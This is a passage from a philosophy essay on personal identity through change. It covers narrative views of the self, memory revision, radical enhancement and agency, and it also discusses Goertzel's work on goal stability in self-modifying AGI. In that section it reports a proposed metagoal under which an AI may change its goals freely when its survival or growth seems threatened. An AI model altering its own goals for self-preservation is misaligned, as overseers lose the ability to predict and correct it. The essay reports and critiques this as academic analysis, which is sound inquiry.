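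Schechtman no longer requires a person to understand her own life in order to survive, so childhood is no longer a difficulty for her view. It is less clear how to weigh the biological, psychological and social strands if they are no longer found together, as might happen if surgeons moved a brain from one body to another.

Olson and Karsten Witt have since argued in "Narrative and Persistence" (2019) that narrative accounts of survival over time have troubling implications for when our lives begin and end, lead to inconsistencies, and involve backward causation. They think a narrativist can avoid these problems only by changing the account in ways that remove its appeal.

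On a simple version of the view, a woman existed at some past time only if her present story includes it. Whether she was at school in 1990 then depends partly on the story she tells tonight. This version has the same trouble with transitivity as direct memory, since her story at sixty may include her life at thirty but not the childhood that she still included at thirty. It would also leave her first weeks and a final coma out of her life, since nobody includes these in her story by her own efforts. The view could be revised to count other people's stories, or to require that a story include only what really happened to the teller, but then when she existed would depend on something other than her own story.

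Schechtman can concede most of this. On her later view, the baby and the patient persist as basic persons without telling any story, and a person develops moral selfhood and can lose it. Her 2001 claim about persistence seems harder to defend, because empathic access is not transitive either.

### What telling a story does to a memory

Owning one's past is also less straightforward if one's memories keep changing. Schechtman notes that the remembered details of an event can change when a person first perceives it, while the memory stabilises, and whenever she recalls it. The changes tend to be systematic, often shifting the memory towards what was likely to have happened. Remembering also uses some of the same neural pathways as imagining the future and thinking about what might have been. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard concludes from such findings that remembering is one operation of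 a larger system whose function is to simulate possible events, so many memory errors are not malfunctions.

Harrelson takes two sceptical arguments from this kind of evidence. He draws the argument from revision out of Strawson's essay:

1. Human memory deeply revises the past.
2. People who tell stories about themselves remember more.
3. So people who tell such stories revise more.
4. The more someone revises, the less accurate her sense of herself.
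5. So it is better for self-knowledge not to tell stories about oneself.

Harrelson accepts the premises about memory. An anecdote can change as a person retells it, and after enough tellings she can't be sure which details were there at the start. But he denies that revision must make a sense of self less accurate. That conclusion assumes that the original experience is the standard and a memory is a fading copy of it, whereas some truths about a life become available only later. A child at a playground could report that she was sitting on a swing next to a girl with curly hair. Only years later could she say, "I met my best friend at the playground", and this remains true even if she has forgotten the swing. Similarly, someone who wrote down every event of 1618 as it happened could not have recorded that the Thirty Years War had begun.

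Harrelson thinks hindsight can reveal something about the past that no faithful recording would contain, but only because things have changed. A person who stayed the same all her life could gain very little of this kind of knowledge.

The argument from selection is about which memories come to mind at all:

1. A person's image of herself biases which events she remembers.
2. So the events she remembers are not sufficient evidence for that image.
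3. We often have independent evidence that someone's self-image is wrong.
4. So we have good reason to doubt the stories people tell about themselves.
5. If a person's self-image has selected her memories in a way she can't control, those memories are no evidence for it.
6. Nobody has good grounds for thinking herself an exception.
7. So nobody should treat her own stories as evidence of what kind of person she is.

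Harrelson's example is a law student who thinks of himself as a self-made man. He easily recalls his own efforts but gives no weight to the three generations of lawyers in his family until his brother mentions them. Harrelson thinks this argument succeeds but that self-knowledge is still possible. The argument relies on showing that some self-images are false, so we must be able to tell some true stories from false ones. Other people don't share the student's bias in his favour, so he can learn about himself by telling his story to people who will correct it.

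Harrelson argues that storytelling gives a person knowledge of herself but does not make her the person she is. He distinguishes identifying with a past self, which is a kind of solidarity, from identifying a past self, which means picking her out in order to describe her. Knowledge requires only the second. A historian of the slave trade doesn't have to feel at one with plantation owners, and a reformed criminal may describe his crimes more truthfully because he doesn't feel at one with the man who committed them. His confession depends on the fact that he is the same man, but does not create that fact. Harrelson compares the "self" in "self-knowledge" to the one in "self-cleaning oven". The oven cleans itself, but there is no special object, a self, that it cleans.

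This is a strong case against anyone who infers identity from the experience of remembering. Schechtman can accept much of it, since she has always held that a person's story must fit the facts and that the person isn't the sole judge of them. She and Harrelson still disagree about whether someone who knows her past well but feels detached from it is missing anything, though if Harrelson is right, that person isn't missing knowledge.

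### Borrowing feelings from the past

In her 2024 paper, Schechtman suggests that such a person lacks a certain use of the past. She starts with anticipation. An exhausted professor can cheer herself up in the last weeks of term by daydreaming about a tropical beach she will never visit, or by looking forward to a holiday she has booked. Both make her feel better, but only looking forward to the booked holiday leaves her open to disappointment, because she is enjoying in advance a pleasure she takes to be already hers. Schechtman calls this borrowing affect, and compares it to a loan against next week's wages. If the holiday falls through, the professor has in a sense borrowed from a pleasure she will never have.

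People also borrow from the past to change how they feel in the present. Schechtman imagines a mediocre used-car salesman whose manager is telling him off. He remembers making the play that won his home town its first championship, and the memory changes how the scolding feels, because he is also the man who did that. It would not matter if he had the colour of the shirts wrong, but he might be crushed to learn that his team had lost or that his part in the win was trivial. A memory used in this way succeeds only if it brings the feeling back and is accurate about whatever the feeling depends on. Schechtman can therefore accept that memory reconstructs the past and still say that some reconstructions fail.

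Such remembering involves "strong identification", in which a person takes a past or future person to be herself and lets that person's fortunes matter to her now. Explaining identity by identification faces the same circularity objection as explaining it by memory. Identifying with William the Conqueror doesn't make someone William. But if identification counts only when it is with the right person, it presupposes the identity it was supposed to explain.

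Schechtman avoids the problem by saying explicitly that strong identification can't by itself settle whether a person at one time is numerically identical to a person at another. On her view, society keeps track of people by keeping track of human beings. A crime in someone's human past is hers even if she has forgotten it, and so is the money from a bond. Children learn early to think of one human life as theirs, and this limits whom they can properly identify with. Strong identification is still necessary, because without it nobody could answer for her past or care about her future in the way that living as a person in Locke's sense requires. Schechtman leaves open that technology might one day change how we keep track of people.

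### The four cases

Empathic access gives the same unexpected result for Vera in all four cases. The successor knows about her brother's sentence only as a date and has lost the anger and loyalty that came with it. By the standard of 2001, that part of Vera's life is no longer the successor's own, however she lost those feelings. The woman who has read ten years of Sunday accounts can explain exactly when the loyalty went, but she feels no more of it than the woman who wakes up without knowing what has changed.

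Vera could be said to survive the gradual cases if each week she needs only to sympathize with her outlook of the week before, which she would, since the two outlooks are nearly the same. But she would sympathize whether or not she understood what was happening, so this condition does not support the understanding requirement. It would also allow a person to survive with no feeling at all for where she started, which Schechtman introduced empathic access to prevent.

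Understanding does matter to the constraints of 1996. Both successors who understood the change can say why they now care about crime rates and not about prisoners. In the gradual and not understood case, the successor can also explain her views fluently, but her explanation is false because she believes she has always held them. If she takes pride in decades of calm good sense, she is proud of something that never happened, and an old friend who remembered her earlier views could correct her. The successor who wakes up changed and uninformed is in some ways better off, because she knows that something has happened and has a reason to ask about it. These differences affect how well the successors can explain and answer for their lives. They don't affect whether Vera survives on the view of *Staying Alive*, since in every case the same human being goes on living among the same people.

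A convert who understands her former self but rejects it is a harder test for Schechtman's view than any of these women. Suppose a woman joined a racist movement at twenty and left it at thirty. She remembers the marches from the inside, including how good it felt to belong, and she can explain why the speeches once persuaded her and why they stopped. She has no sympathy left for her younger self, so by Schechtman's 2001 standard she has lost her past, even though she understands it better than most people understand theirs.

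The 2024 account fits the convert better. Schechtman thinks borrowing works for painful feelings too, such as regret, though she doesn't argue for this in detail. The convert's shame about the marches depends on her taking the young woman who cheered to be herself, and it would go away if she found out she had never been there. She can own that past while condemning it. How well she understands her change of mind is a separate matter, since a woman who had left the movement without ever working out why could be just as ashamed.

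## The view that growth must be slow enough to follow

Schechtman's conditions concern how a person understands her past after she has changed, but Ben Goertzel is more interested in what a mind knows about itself while it is changing. In "When Should Two Minds Be Considered Versions of One Another?" (International Journal of Machine Consciousness, 2012), he proposes that a mind can become very different and still have what he calls continuity of self, provided it can follow its growth as it happens.

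### Forecasts and checks

At each step, the mind has a model of what it has recently been and what it will soon become. It changes a little, then compares what it has become with what it expected. The self continues as long as the two keep matching well enough. The mind never has to predict its last stage from its first, so the view relies on overlapping chains, as psychological continuity does, but it also requires self-knowledge at every link.

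Vera's Sunday accounts follow almost exactly this procedure. In the case where her change is gradual and not understood, she has no such accounts and seems to fail the test. But she does make a forecast of a kind, since every Sunday she expects to be much the same in a week, and she is very nearly right. She could pass a lenient version of the test 520 times in a row while turning into someone else. To exclude her, the test must also cover longer periods. The effect of 52 adjustments might be plain if she read her diary from a year earlier.

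The view fits growing up fairly well because the forecasts it requires are short, and even a four-year-old has a rough idea of what she will be like tomorrow. But a newborn survives without any such forecast. So continuity of self is more plausible as a condition on minds that already have a self-model than as a condition on survival in general.

### A thousandfold gain overnight

A mind that suddenly became a thousand times more intelligent would fail the test, because it could not have formed the forecast. In chess, someone who could predict every move of a much stronger player would be just as strong, because she could play those moves herself. A weaker player can predict that the stronger one will win, but not how. Similarly, a mind facing an enormous gain in intelligence might correctly expect its successor to solve problems that it cannot yet solve itself, without any idea which problems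 the successor will think worth solving.

Looking back is easier, because the successor may understand its predecessor better than the predecessor understood itself. But the successor has no detailed expectation to compare itself with, so it can't tell whether it became what its predecessor thought it was becoming.

The same gain in steps of 10 per cent would take 73 steps, and each might be small enough to forecast. How long the process must last depends on how quickly the mind gets to know itself after each step, and a very fast mind might need only an afternoon. "Slow" here is relative to a mind's power to predict itself, so, oddly, even the abrupt and understood case might count as slow enough. Vera's successor is calmer than Vera and wants different things, but she is not vastly more intelligent, and Vera could probably model her about as well as she models a colleague. After months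 of study, Vera might forecast the whole change accurately, and it would then meet the requirement even though it happens in a single night.

### Minds as graphs

Goertzel also offers a mathematical account of when one mind is a version of another. It treats a mind as a transition graph, a set of states with arrows showing which state can lead to which. A path is a series of arrows joined end to end.

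A very small piece of Vera's mind can serve as an example. She hears of a death in prison (*H*), becomes angry (*A*), writes to the minister (*W*) and goes back to the news. The arrows are *H*→*A*, *A*→*W* and *W*→*H*. Her successor reads a crime report (*R*), calculates (*C*), writes a memo (*M*) and goes back to the reports. The successor's arrows are *R*→*C*, *C*→*M* and *M*→*R*, plus *R*→*M* for reports so familiar that she skips the calculation.

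A mapping from Vera to her successor sends each state to a state and each path to a path. Suppose it sends *H* to *R*, *A* to *C* and *W* to *M*. If it also sends *H*→*A* to *R*→*C*, and *A*→*W* to *C*→*M*, then it ought to send the joined path *H*→*A*→*W* to *R*→*C*→*M*. Mathematicians call a mapping that respects joining in this way a functor. (It must also send the empty path at a state, which amounts to staying put, to an empty path.)

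Two real minds will rarely match exactly, so Goertzel uses approximate functors. For example, the mapping might send *H*→*A*→*W* to the shortcut *R*→*M*, which begins and ends in the right places but leaves out one state. If that counts as a small discrepancy, the mapping is still approximately a functor.

A later mind is a close instance of an earlier one if a good mapping of this kind connects them directly. It is a distant instance if a chain of close instances connects them, even when the direct mapping is poor. Goertzel conjectures a link between distant instances and continuity of self, but at least one direction of that link looks doubtful. Vera's two gradual cases involve the same adjustments, so they produce nearly the same series of graphs, apart from the states in which she reads and checks her accounts. If one series is a chain of close instances, the other very nearly is too,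 yet Vera follows her own growth in only one of them.

### What the mapping leaves out

Some simple tests, not Goertzel's own, show that the definition needs a further condition. One mapping sends all three of Vera's states to *M*, and every path to the empty path at *M*. Joining two empty paths gives an empty path, so this mapping preserves composition perfectly. It would also do so if the second "mind" were a stone with a single state.

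Ruling out that one mapping isn't enough. The paths through a graph form a free category, in which the only equations between paths are those that follow from how paths are joined. To define a functor out of a free category, one only has to choose where each state and each single arrow goes, so that each arrow's image runs between the images of its endpoints. These choices determine where the longer paths go. Since the successor can get from any of her three states to any other, all 27 ways of assigning Vera's states to hers extend to exact functors.

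Extra conditions rule out most of the 27 assignments. Only six send different states to different states, and three of those also send each arrow to a single arrow. If states that take in news must map to states that do the same, and states that produce letters must map to states that produce documents, only the original mapping is left. But that condition depends on what the states are for, which the graph alone does not show. Even the original mapping pairs Vera's anger with her successor's arithmetic, so two minds can match in structure even though what the earlier one cared about is gone.

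Another difficulty is that keeping each mapping accurate puts no useful limit on the error across a long chain unless there is also a limit on how errors build up. Suppose each weekly mapping is off by at most 0.01 on some scale. If later mappings never magnify earlier errors, the combined mapping may be off by as much as 5.2 after 520 weeks. If each mapping can magnify existing errors by 1 per cent, that limit rises to about 176. These are worst cases, and errors may partly cancel.

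Besides the mathematics, Goertzel appeals to the value of comprehensible growth. He thinks it is better for a mind to understand what it is growing into than for a superior mind to suddenly take its place. Many people would share this preference, but it is a reason to choose slow growth even if a mind would survive fast growth, so it doesn't show that fast growth is fatal.

### Goals that change less and less

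In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. He thinks such a system will have a drive for individuation, which maintains its boundaries and identity, and a drive for self-transcendence, which carries it into forms that its earlier versions couldn't comprehend. He doubts that a designer can control the balance between these drives by making part of the program unchangeable, since changes in the adaptable parts will often bypass it. He instead proposes metagoals, which are goals about how the system's other goals may change.

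The simplest metagoal uses a measure of distance between sets of goals, *d*. If *G*(*t*) is the system's set of goals at time *t* and *N* is a short interval, the system tries to ensure that

*d*(*G*(*t*+*N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* · *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t*−*N*)), where *c* < 1.

Each change must be smaller than the previous one by at least a fixed proportion. If the goals first move 10 units and each later change is 80 per cent of the one before, the next changes are 8 and 6.4 units, and the eleventh is about 1. The changes add up to at most 50 units, so the goals settle, though far from where they started.

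Goertzel then considers the whole system. Let *F* be the operation that takes the probabilities of all its possible states, including its goals and memories, from one long interval to the next. A contraction is an operation that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. By the contraction mapping theorem, a contraction on a suitable space has exactly one fixed point, which repeated application approaches from any starting point. For example, halving a number and adding 5 is a contraction. Starting from 0 it gives 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and starting from 100 it gives 55, 32.5 and 21.25. Both sequences approach the fixed point, 10.

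Goertzel argues that a system pursuing the metagoal will make *F* a contraction on average, so the system will approach a stable statistical pattern. Chance events will keep disturbing its goals, but the disturbances should stay small.

This argument has a gap, because the metagoal shrinks successive changes within one system, whereas a contraction brings different systems closer together. Suppose goals are points on a line, and one system starts at 0 and another at 1,000. If both move up by 10, then 8, then 6.4, and so on, both satisfy the metagoal, but they settle at 50 and 1,050, still 1,000 apart. Goertzel does call his proofs rough sketches, and his list of ways the argument could fail includes systems with several stable sets of goals, as well as a metagoal too weak to matter, rare catastrophes, and a measure of distance that misses important changes.

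A true contraction would also be ill-suited to preserving a particular person, because repeating it leads to the same place from every starting point. If Vera and a prison governor who despises her ran the same updates, they would end up statistically alike. An agent that wants to keep its own goals needs where it settles to depend on where it started.

In more flexible versions, the metagoal and the measure of distance may also change, provided their changes shrink too. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) describes a more limited use of contraction in a framework called MetaMo. A MetaMo agent appraises its situation and then decides what to do. A contraction condition on the two steps together is meant to stop small disturbances from growing into large differences in behaviour within a few cycles.

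If an AI's goals change greatly before they settle, their eventual stability does little for someone who cares about the original goals. In an earlier post on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben, Goertzel imagined an AI whose goal includes improving that same goal in keeping with its spirit. The improved goal contains the same clause, which produces a series of goals *G*, *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on. He suggested that neighbouring goals far along the series might be almost identical, as with the stages of drawing a Koch snowflake, a fractal whose first few stages look quite different from one another but whose hundredth stage is very close to the next. But an AI with human-like goals would be at the start of the series, and he knew of no reason to think that its goals wouldn't drift radically.

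### Self-understanding as a by-product

Goertzel thinks that requiring changes to keep shrinking would become too restrictive for very capable systems. He describes a looser aim, moderated goal evolution, which lets a system's goals change by at most some amount *k* in each interval but never requires them to stop changing. After *n* intervals, the goals could be as far as *nk* from where they began.

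To pursue this aim, a system with plenty of computing power might simulate many possible versions of itself and reject those whose goals or behaviour would change too much. The mathematical model is Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that certain continuous operations have a fixed point but, unlike the contraction theorem, gives no method for finding it. The system's search through its possible modifications takes the place of such a method.

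The search only works if the system can predict what its variants would do. A modification that made the system too complicated to predict would ruin the next search, so the system has a reason to avoid such modifications, or to simplify itself when it is becoming hard to predict. Goertzel concludes that pursuing moderated goal evolution through this search tends to bring a high degree of self-understanding. He finds a weaker form of this pressure in the contraction-based metagoals, because they only require the system to keep finding the next small stabilizing step.

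This is a good reason to expect a mind that successfully manages its own growth to understand itself, but it doesn't show that a mind needs self-understanding to remain itself. A program that never rewrites itself has perfectly stable goals and may understand nothing. The self-understanding involved is also narrow, since a system could predict how far its goals will move without any sympathy for its earlier outlook. The system may also achieve this understanding by rejecting forms of growth it can't predict, which limits self-transcendence.

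By 2024, Goertzel didn't want that limit to be absolute. He suggested a hybrid metagoal under which a system normally keeps its goals stable or lets them evolve moderately, but may change them more freely if they go badly unsatisfied for a long time. It may also modify itself more adventurously if neither stability nor moderate evolution seems compatible with its survival or growth.

### Memories that no longer seem worth keeping

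The philosopher Nicholas Agar also worries about large gaps, but he is not confident that small steps remove the problem. A review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his main distinction between moderate enhancement, which improves human abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible, and radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond. Agar accepts some moderate enhancement and opposes all radical enhancement.

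One of Agar's arguments concerns autobiographical memory, the memory of events in one's own life. Like Schechtman, he accepts that remembering is reconstruction. He thinks a person fills in stored outlines with her background knowledge, skills and present values, and that this can go wrong. His example is Ronald Reagan, who reportedly forgot in his last years that he had been president. Agar speculates that Reagan's outlines of his presidency may have survived, but that he had lost the knowledge he needed to fill them in.

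John Danaher, writing for IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technology, reconstructs the argument in four steps:

1. Autobiographical memories are integral to our identities.
2. Remembering draws on many background mental resources to rebuild those memories.
3. Radical enhancement will change these resources so much that we may no longer be able, or willing, to rebuild them.
4. So radical enhancement will undermine our identities.

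Agar's own conclusion is more cautious than the last line. He claims only that radical enhancement could undermine identity and that taking the risk would be imprudent. He intends the argument to apply both to numerical identity and to what makes continued existence worth having.

Danaher was proud of having ridden 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote, but a radically enhanced successor might find the ride too trivial to remember. Agar takes a similar case from Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, in which Anaplian leaves a world with sixteenth-century technology and acquires enormous strength, new senses and the ability to switch off pain. She comes to care less and less about who she was. The example is weaker than it could be because Anaplian's people were backward and patriarchal, so she had good reasons to lose interest in them even without enhancement.

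The words "or willing" in the third step matter a great deal because Danaher's successor, unlike Reagan with his presidency, could remember the bike ride, perhaps from a perfect recording, but wouldn't bother. On a causal view of survival, a memory still links the earlier and later selves even if it is never used. The argument is therefore much stronger about what makes survival worthwhile than about numerical identity. Danaher explains the point about worth by comparing enhancement to smoking. Someone who starts to smoke creates a future self who will want cigarettes more than health, so she can't rely on that self to protect her present interests. Similarly, people who love their present lives can't rely on enhanced successors to care about those lives.

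Danaher objects in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) that radical enhancement could be gradual, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. This is essentially Goertzel's proposal. Agar replies in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014) that abrupt change is more frightening, but gradual change can still be worth resisting, just as dementia is unwelcome even when it comes on slowly.

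The comparison with dementia is unfair in one respect, since enhancement adds abilities rather than destroying them. But it shows that a bad outcome is still bad when it comes about slowly. Agar says that posthumans and chimpanzees are not objectively inferior, but that his own values make it imprudent for him to become either. He values Jane Austen's novels for what they show about human beings, and he values human ways of relating to the people he loves. If an enhanced successor would care about neither, being able to follow the change week by week would not preserve what he values.

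### Growing up a second time

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, had already defended radical enhancement against a similar worry. Walter Glannon had argued that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because the psychological connections that hold a person together could not last that long. Bostrom replied that people can have projects lasting centuries, and that better memory could preserve the older connections. Glannon's argument would also imply that it is undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults don't remember what being a small child was like.

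Bostrom agrees that some transformations would destroy a person. If Joe Bloggs turned into Joseph Haydn, he would lose all his memories, his goals and his whole personality, and it is not clear that Bloggs would still exist to enjoy being Haydn. Becoming posthuman, which for Bostrom means gaining at least one general capacity far beyond anything humans can now reach, need not involve such losses. He thinks the case for survival is strongest if the change adds abilities without removing old ones or preventing their use, happens gradually through steps the person freely and competently chooses, and fits her life story and self-conception. She should also keep her old memories and many of her basic desires and relationships.

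Goertzel's view has most in common with the conditions about gradual change and self-conception. But Bostrom says that enough of a person's identity could survive even if a change failed some of the conditions on his list, and that technology should not face a stricter standard than migration, a new career or religious conversion. Vera's gradual and understood change meets the conditions about pace and choice, but it takes away a vivid memory and her most important aims. If Bostrom's list is a reasonable guide, those losses should worry her more than the speed of the change.

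His main argument is that the size of the change is not in itself an objection to becoming posthuman. If an infant keeps her identity as she becomes an adult, an adult could keep hers through an equally profound change into a posthuman. On a stricter standard, becoming posthuman would break identity, but so would growing up, which nobody thinks is a misfortune.

Agar answers the comparison between radical enhancement and growing up, which Danaher discusses in Bostrom and Toby Ord's version. Agar expects radical enhancement to be more abrupt than growing up, and he thinks childhood and adulthood have different roles. Childhood prepares a person for adulthood, when she can make "final and decisive plans about one's life". That is why parents stop an eight-year-old from getting married. Someone who expects to be radically enhanced puts herself back in the child's position. Her present commitments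 become provisional, and she has no posthuman parents to tell her which of them she will regret. If each enhanced self wants further enhancement, she may never leave that position.

Philosophical Disquisitions objects that this comes close to defining adulthood as the stage after which no further change of values is desirable. It also notes that guides will exist once someone has gone first. They would help those who follow, but only if they can explain what they have become to people who don't yet have the abilities it involves. The first person to change would have no guide, and the short, checkable steps of continuity of self would be most useful to her.

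*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* raises a different difficulty for Bostrom's side. It starts from Parfit's contrast between reductionism and the more intuitive belief that identity is something further. It argues that the usual reasons for wanting to become posthuman make sense only if the intuitive belief is true, but that the usual reasons for thinking it possible make sense only if reductionism is true. Someone who accepts Parfit's view of what matters in survival could reject the first of these claims.

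### Whose steps they are

In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) proposes reaching radical enhancement without radically changing anyone. Each generation would receive a moderate improvement and live with it until it became normal, and the next generation would decide whether to go further. After enough generations, people would have abilities that are radical by today's standards but not by their own. Brennan says that if the only available next step were ever radical, they should not take it.

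To make this work, Brennan compares each person's enhancements with her own baseline, which he would measure at two years old or later. People born late in the process would have to receive some enhancements before birth or in early childhood, before they had values or memories to lose. Humanity would then cross the gap without any individual having to cross it. Brennan accepts that the people at the end might lose touch with their unenhanced ancestors, but he considers that part of progress.

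Brennan allows one exception. Suppose a community refuses every enhancement for generations, as the Amish avoid much modern technology, and one member then wants to join everyone else. She would need a radical change to catch up. He would allow it after a full assessment and proper consent, on the model of legal voluntary euthanasia, and says she may choose to "psychologically euthanise" herself.

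On Goertzel's view, if she lived long enough, she could go through the missing generations' improvements gradually, learning how each had changed her before taking the next. Brennan's rule would count that as a radical change too, because it compares her with her own baseline, whereas Goertzel's test compares her only with the person she was just before each improvement.

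## The view that understanding is needed for agency, not for survival

Brennan would let the woman from the unenhanced community change radically if she gave proper consent, even though he likens the change to euthanasia. Her consent bears on whether the change is her own doing, not on whether she survives it. People survive many changes that are not their doing. A brain tumour, for example, can alter what makes a man angry or tender. His family may say he has become someone else, but they keep visiting the same patient, and they don't treat his new temper as something he did.

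The case is less clear when a person does something on purpose and it changes her. Suppose a traveller takes malaria tablets that make her irritable for a year. She meant to take the tablets but not to become irritable, because she didn't know they could have that effect. Elizabeth Anscombe gave a simple account of such cases in *Intention* (1957). A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's plank. His sawing is a single action, which is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank".

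Vera is in a similar position when she gives the device its vague instruction and goes to sleep. She intentionally makes herself better at her work. The device does this partly by ending her loyalty to her brother, which she doesn't intentionally end, although she pressed the switch. This suggests a plausible reading of the agency form of the understanding requirement, on which a change is an agent's own act only under the descriptions she understood. This reading doesn't imply that Vera dies in the night. It also doesn't excuse her, since people are responsible for more than they intend. She was reckless with a powerful device, like someone who drives after two days without sleep, though that is a different charge from betraying her brother.

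### One life to lead

Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, explains why it matters to a person to be the author of her changes. Replying to Parfit, Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes a person the same subject of experience as whoever has her body in the future. Korsgaard argues that the person still has practical reasons to regard that future subject as the same agent as herself.

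Korsgaard's argument starts with what unifies a person at a single moment. A person is a bundle of desires, habits and plans, many of which conflict. After surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of a brain, the halves can sometimes work separately. One man with a split brain went to hug his wife with one hand and tried to shove her off with the other. The halves share one body, so they have to resolve such conflicts to get anything done. Deliberation brings a further kind of unity. Someone who is deciding what to do thinks of herself as choosing between her desires for reasons, rather than waiting to see which is strongest. For Korsgaard, this means identifying with some principle or way of choosing.

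The argument extends over time because most of what people care about doing takes time. As Korsgaard puts it, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." A woman who writes the first chapter of a book has little reason to write it unless someone will write the rest, and she thinks of that later writer as herself. Korsgaard finds it misleading even to picture a series of agents who occupy her body in turn and need one another's help, since this assumes that the present agent already has reasons of her own that don't involve the later ones. Without a future to plan for, the woman would hardly count as writing a book.

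Parfit compared a person to a nation, which is nothing more than its citizens living together in a territory. Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state, which exists only when citizens have adopted a way of settling conflicts and making decisions. Her comparison is useful for thinking about self-modification. When a state amends its constitution by its own procedures, the change is its own act, which it would not be if an occupying army imposed the same text.

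Korsgaard takes a similar view of people. She suspects that philosophers' stories about mad surgeons who alter someone's character seem to show a loss of identity partly because the change comes from outside. She might prefer to overcome her own cowardice by surgery or medication, because that would be easier than practice. The method wouldn't matter as long as she chose it herself, a good will lay behind her wish for courage, and the resulting courage was authentic.

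Vera chooses to use the device in all four cases, but that doesn't make every change her own under this test. The coward wants courage and gets it. When Vera gives her vague instruction, she wants to be better at her work, and she also gets new goals that she never considered. Korsgaard doesn't explicitly require understanding, but her account needs some of it, because a person can't choose a change that she has no idea of.

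Korsgaard doesn't separate agency from survival as sharply as the view in this section does. She says that a person changed by wholly external forces lacks the sort of continuity that identity needs. Taken literally, this is hard to believe. Suppose a cult drugs a woman until she has new loyalties, and she later sues for what it did to her. If the drugging had ended her existence, the claim would belong to a dead woman's estate. Korsgaard adds that she means the continuity needed for what matters to a person in her own identity. One can accept that the woman lost this kind of continuity, and that the loss mattered a great deal, while leaving numerical identity to Parfit or the animalists. Korsgaard also admits that it can be hard to tell outside forces from a person's own activity, as when someone changes drastically after a tragedy.

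### Making sense to oneself

Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, distinguishes knowing who one is from remaining the same person. A man in an identity crisis may say that he no longer knows who he is, because his picture of himself no longer makes sense or fits his experience, but neither he nor anyone else doubts that he is the same man. Velleman thinks philosophers sometimes confuse the qualities essential to a person's sense of who he is with the qualities that make him one person over time.

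Velleman thinks people's picture of themselves matters because it affects their conduct. Thinking of oneself as shy, or as interested in jazz, can help make it true. In his theory of action, people are guided partly by a wish to do what makes sense to them, and they are agents in the full sense only when this wish helps guide what they do. In his best-known example, from the earlier essay "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), he imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's offhand comments provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that weeks of accumulated grievances had hardened into a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve had sharpened his replies. His own desires caused the break, but it seems to him that his resentment, rather than he himself, ended the friendship.

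Vera's gradual change, which she does not understand, is like that quarrel. Each week she makes sense to herself, because she believes she has always held her current views. Her letters and meetings are her own acts because she knows what she is doing, just as the man in the story knew what he was saying with each remark. But over ten years the aims behind those acts change without her knowing it. Making sense to oneself each day is therefore enough to own that day's acts, but not a change that takes place over many days.

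Velleman has used the link between agency and self-understanding to argue for honesty. Suppose two people would both gain by cooperating, but each would do better by defecting, whatever the other did. One promises to cooperate but plans to defect. If she considers her plan from the other's perspective, she has to imagine him seeing through it, which would make it pointless, so she should drop it. But if he sees that she has dropped it, it might work after all. Velleman concludes that she can't get a stable understanding of what she is doing, and so has a reason to be sincere. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, accepts that an unstable self-understanding compromises agency but denies that deceit has to be unstable, because the plan would make perfect sense to an accomplice and the deceiver need only be able to imagine having one.

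Hinchman thinks that when a person commits herself to doing something, her later self is her accomplice. She has to expect that what she is doing will make sense when she looks back on it. Unlike Korsgaard, he doesn't think she has to share a principle with the self who will act. His view makes it easier to see how someone could commit herself to a deep change, since her successor may well have different principles.

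It might also seem to make commitment too easy, because a device that changes a person could make her pleased about it. Hinchman's treatment of a puzzle by Gregory Kavka suggests why that wouldn't help. A billionaire will pay a woman a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a day or two. She will get the money for the intention, whether or not she drinks, so she can see that by noon she'll have no reason to drink. Kavka concludes that she can't form the intention. The philosopher Michael Bratman explains this by saying that she would regret drinking. Hinchman changes the case so that the woman has an important lecture to prepare, and reopening the question would be worse for her than being ill. Now she wouldn't regret drinking, and she would regret having stopped to reconsider. Hinchman, who had earlier thought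 otherwise, holds that she still can't intend to drink, because her lack of regret has nothing to do with any reason for drinking.

Vera can expect her successor to have no regrets either, since the successor will judge the change by its usefulness and find it useful. But if the device installs that contentment too, the contentment has no connection with Vera's reasons for changing, so it isn't evidence that those reasons were good or that she had any.

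### Deciding and predicting

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran distinguished between knowing one's mind by making it up and knowing it from evidence. The distinction affects what kind of understanding could make a change one's own. Someone who wonders whether she believes there will be a war can usually answer by thinking about armies and treaties, and in making up her mind she knows what she believes. She could also treat the question as one about a particular person's psychology and look for evidence in how she behaves. A patient in psychoanalysis may have to rely on such evidence. Her analyst persuades her, on good evidence, that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her, yet when she thinks about the parent, she sees nothing to be angry about. She has discovered her anger as someone else might. Korsgaard, following Kant, makes a related distinction between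 explaining or predicting one's actions and choosing or justifying them.

Vera's Sunday accounts predict what she will feel and want next week. She could read them as she reads the weather forecast, and they could be perfectly accurate without making anything in them her decision. If she changed her mind about prisons by thinking, she would ask whether prisoners' lives matter in themselves or only for their effect on crime. She can learn from the account which answer she will accept, but not which answer is right.

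On this view, a change can be Vera's own even if she doesn't reason her way to it, as long as she decides to make it. She can decide, for reasons she has now, to have the device calm her down, just as a frightened speaker can decide to take a pill. Changing a belief this way is more suspect, because a belief, unlike a calmer temper, should be based on evidence. If Vera used the device to make herself believe that harsh prisons reduce crime, she would believe it without having found out whether it's true.

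Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist shows how little foresight can achieve by itself. The socialist expects his ideals to fade, and he has made his wife promise never to let him take back the land he is giving away. He tells her that if he loses those ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Suppose he does lose them and, in middle age, asks her to release him from the promise.

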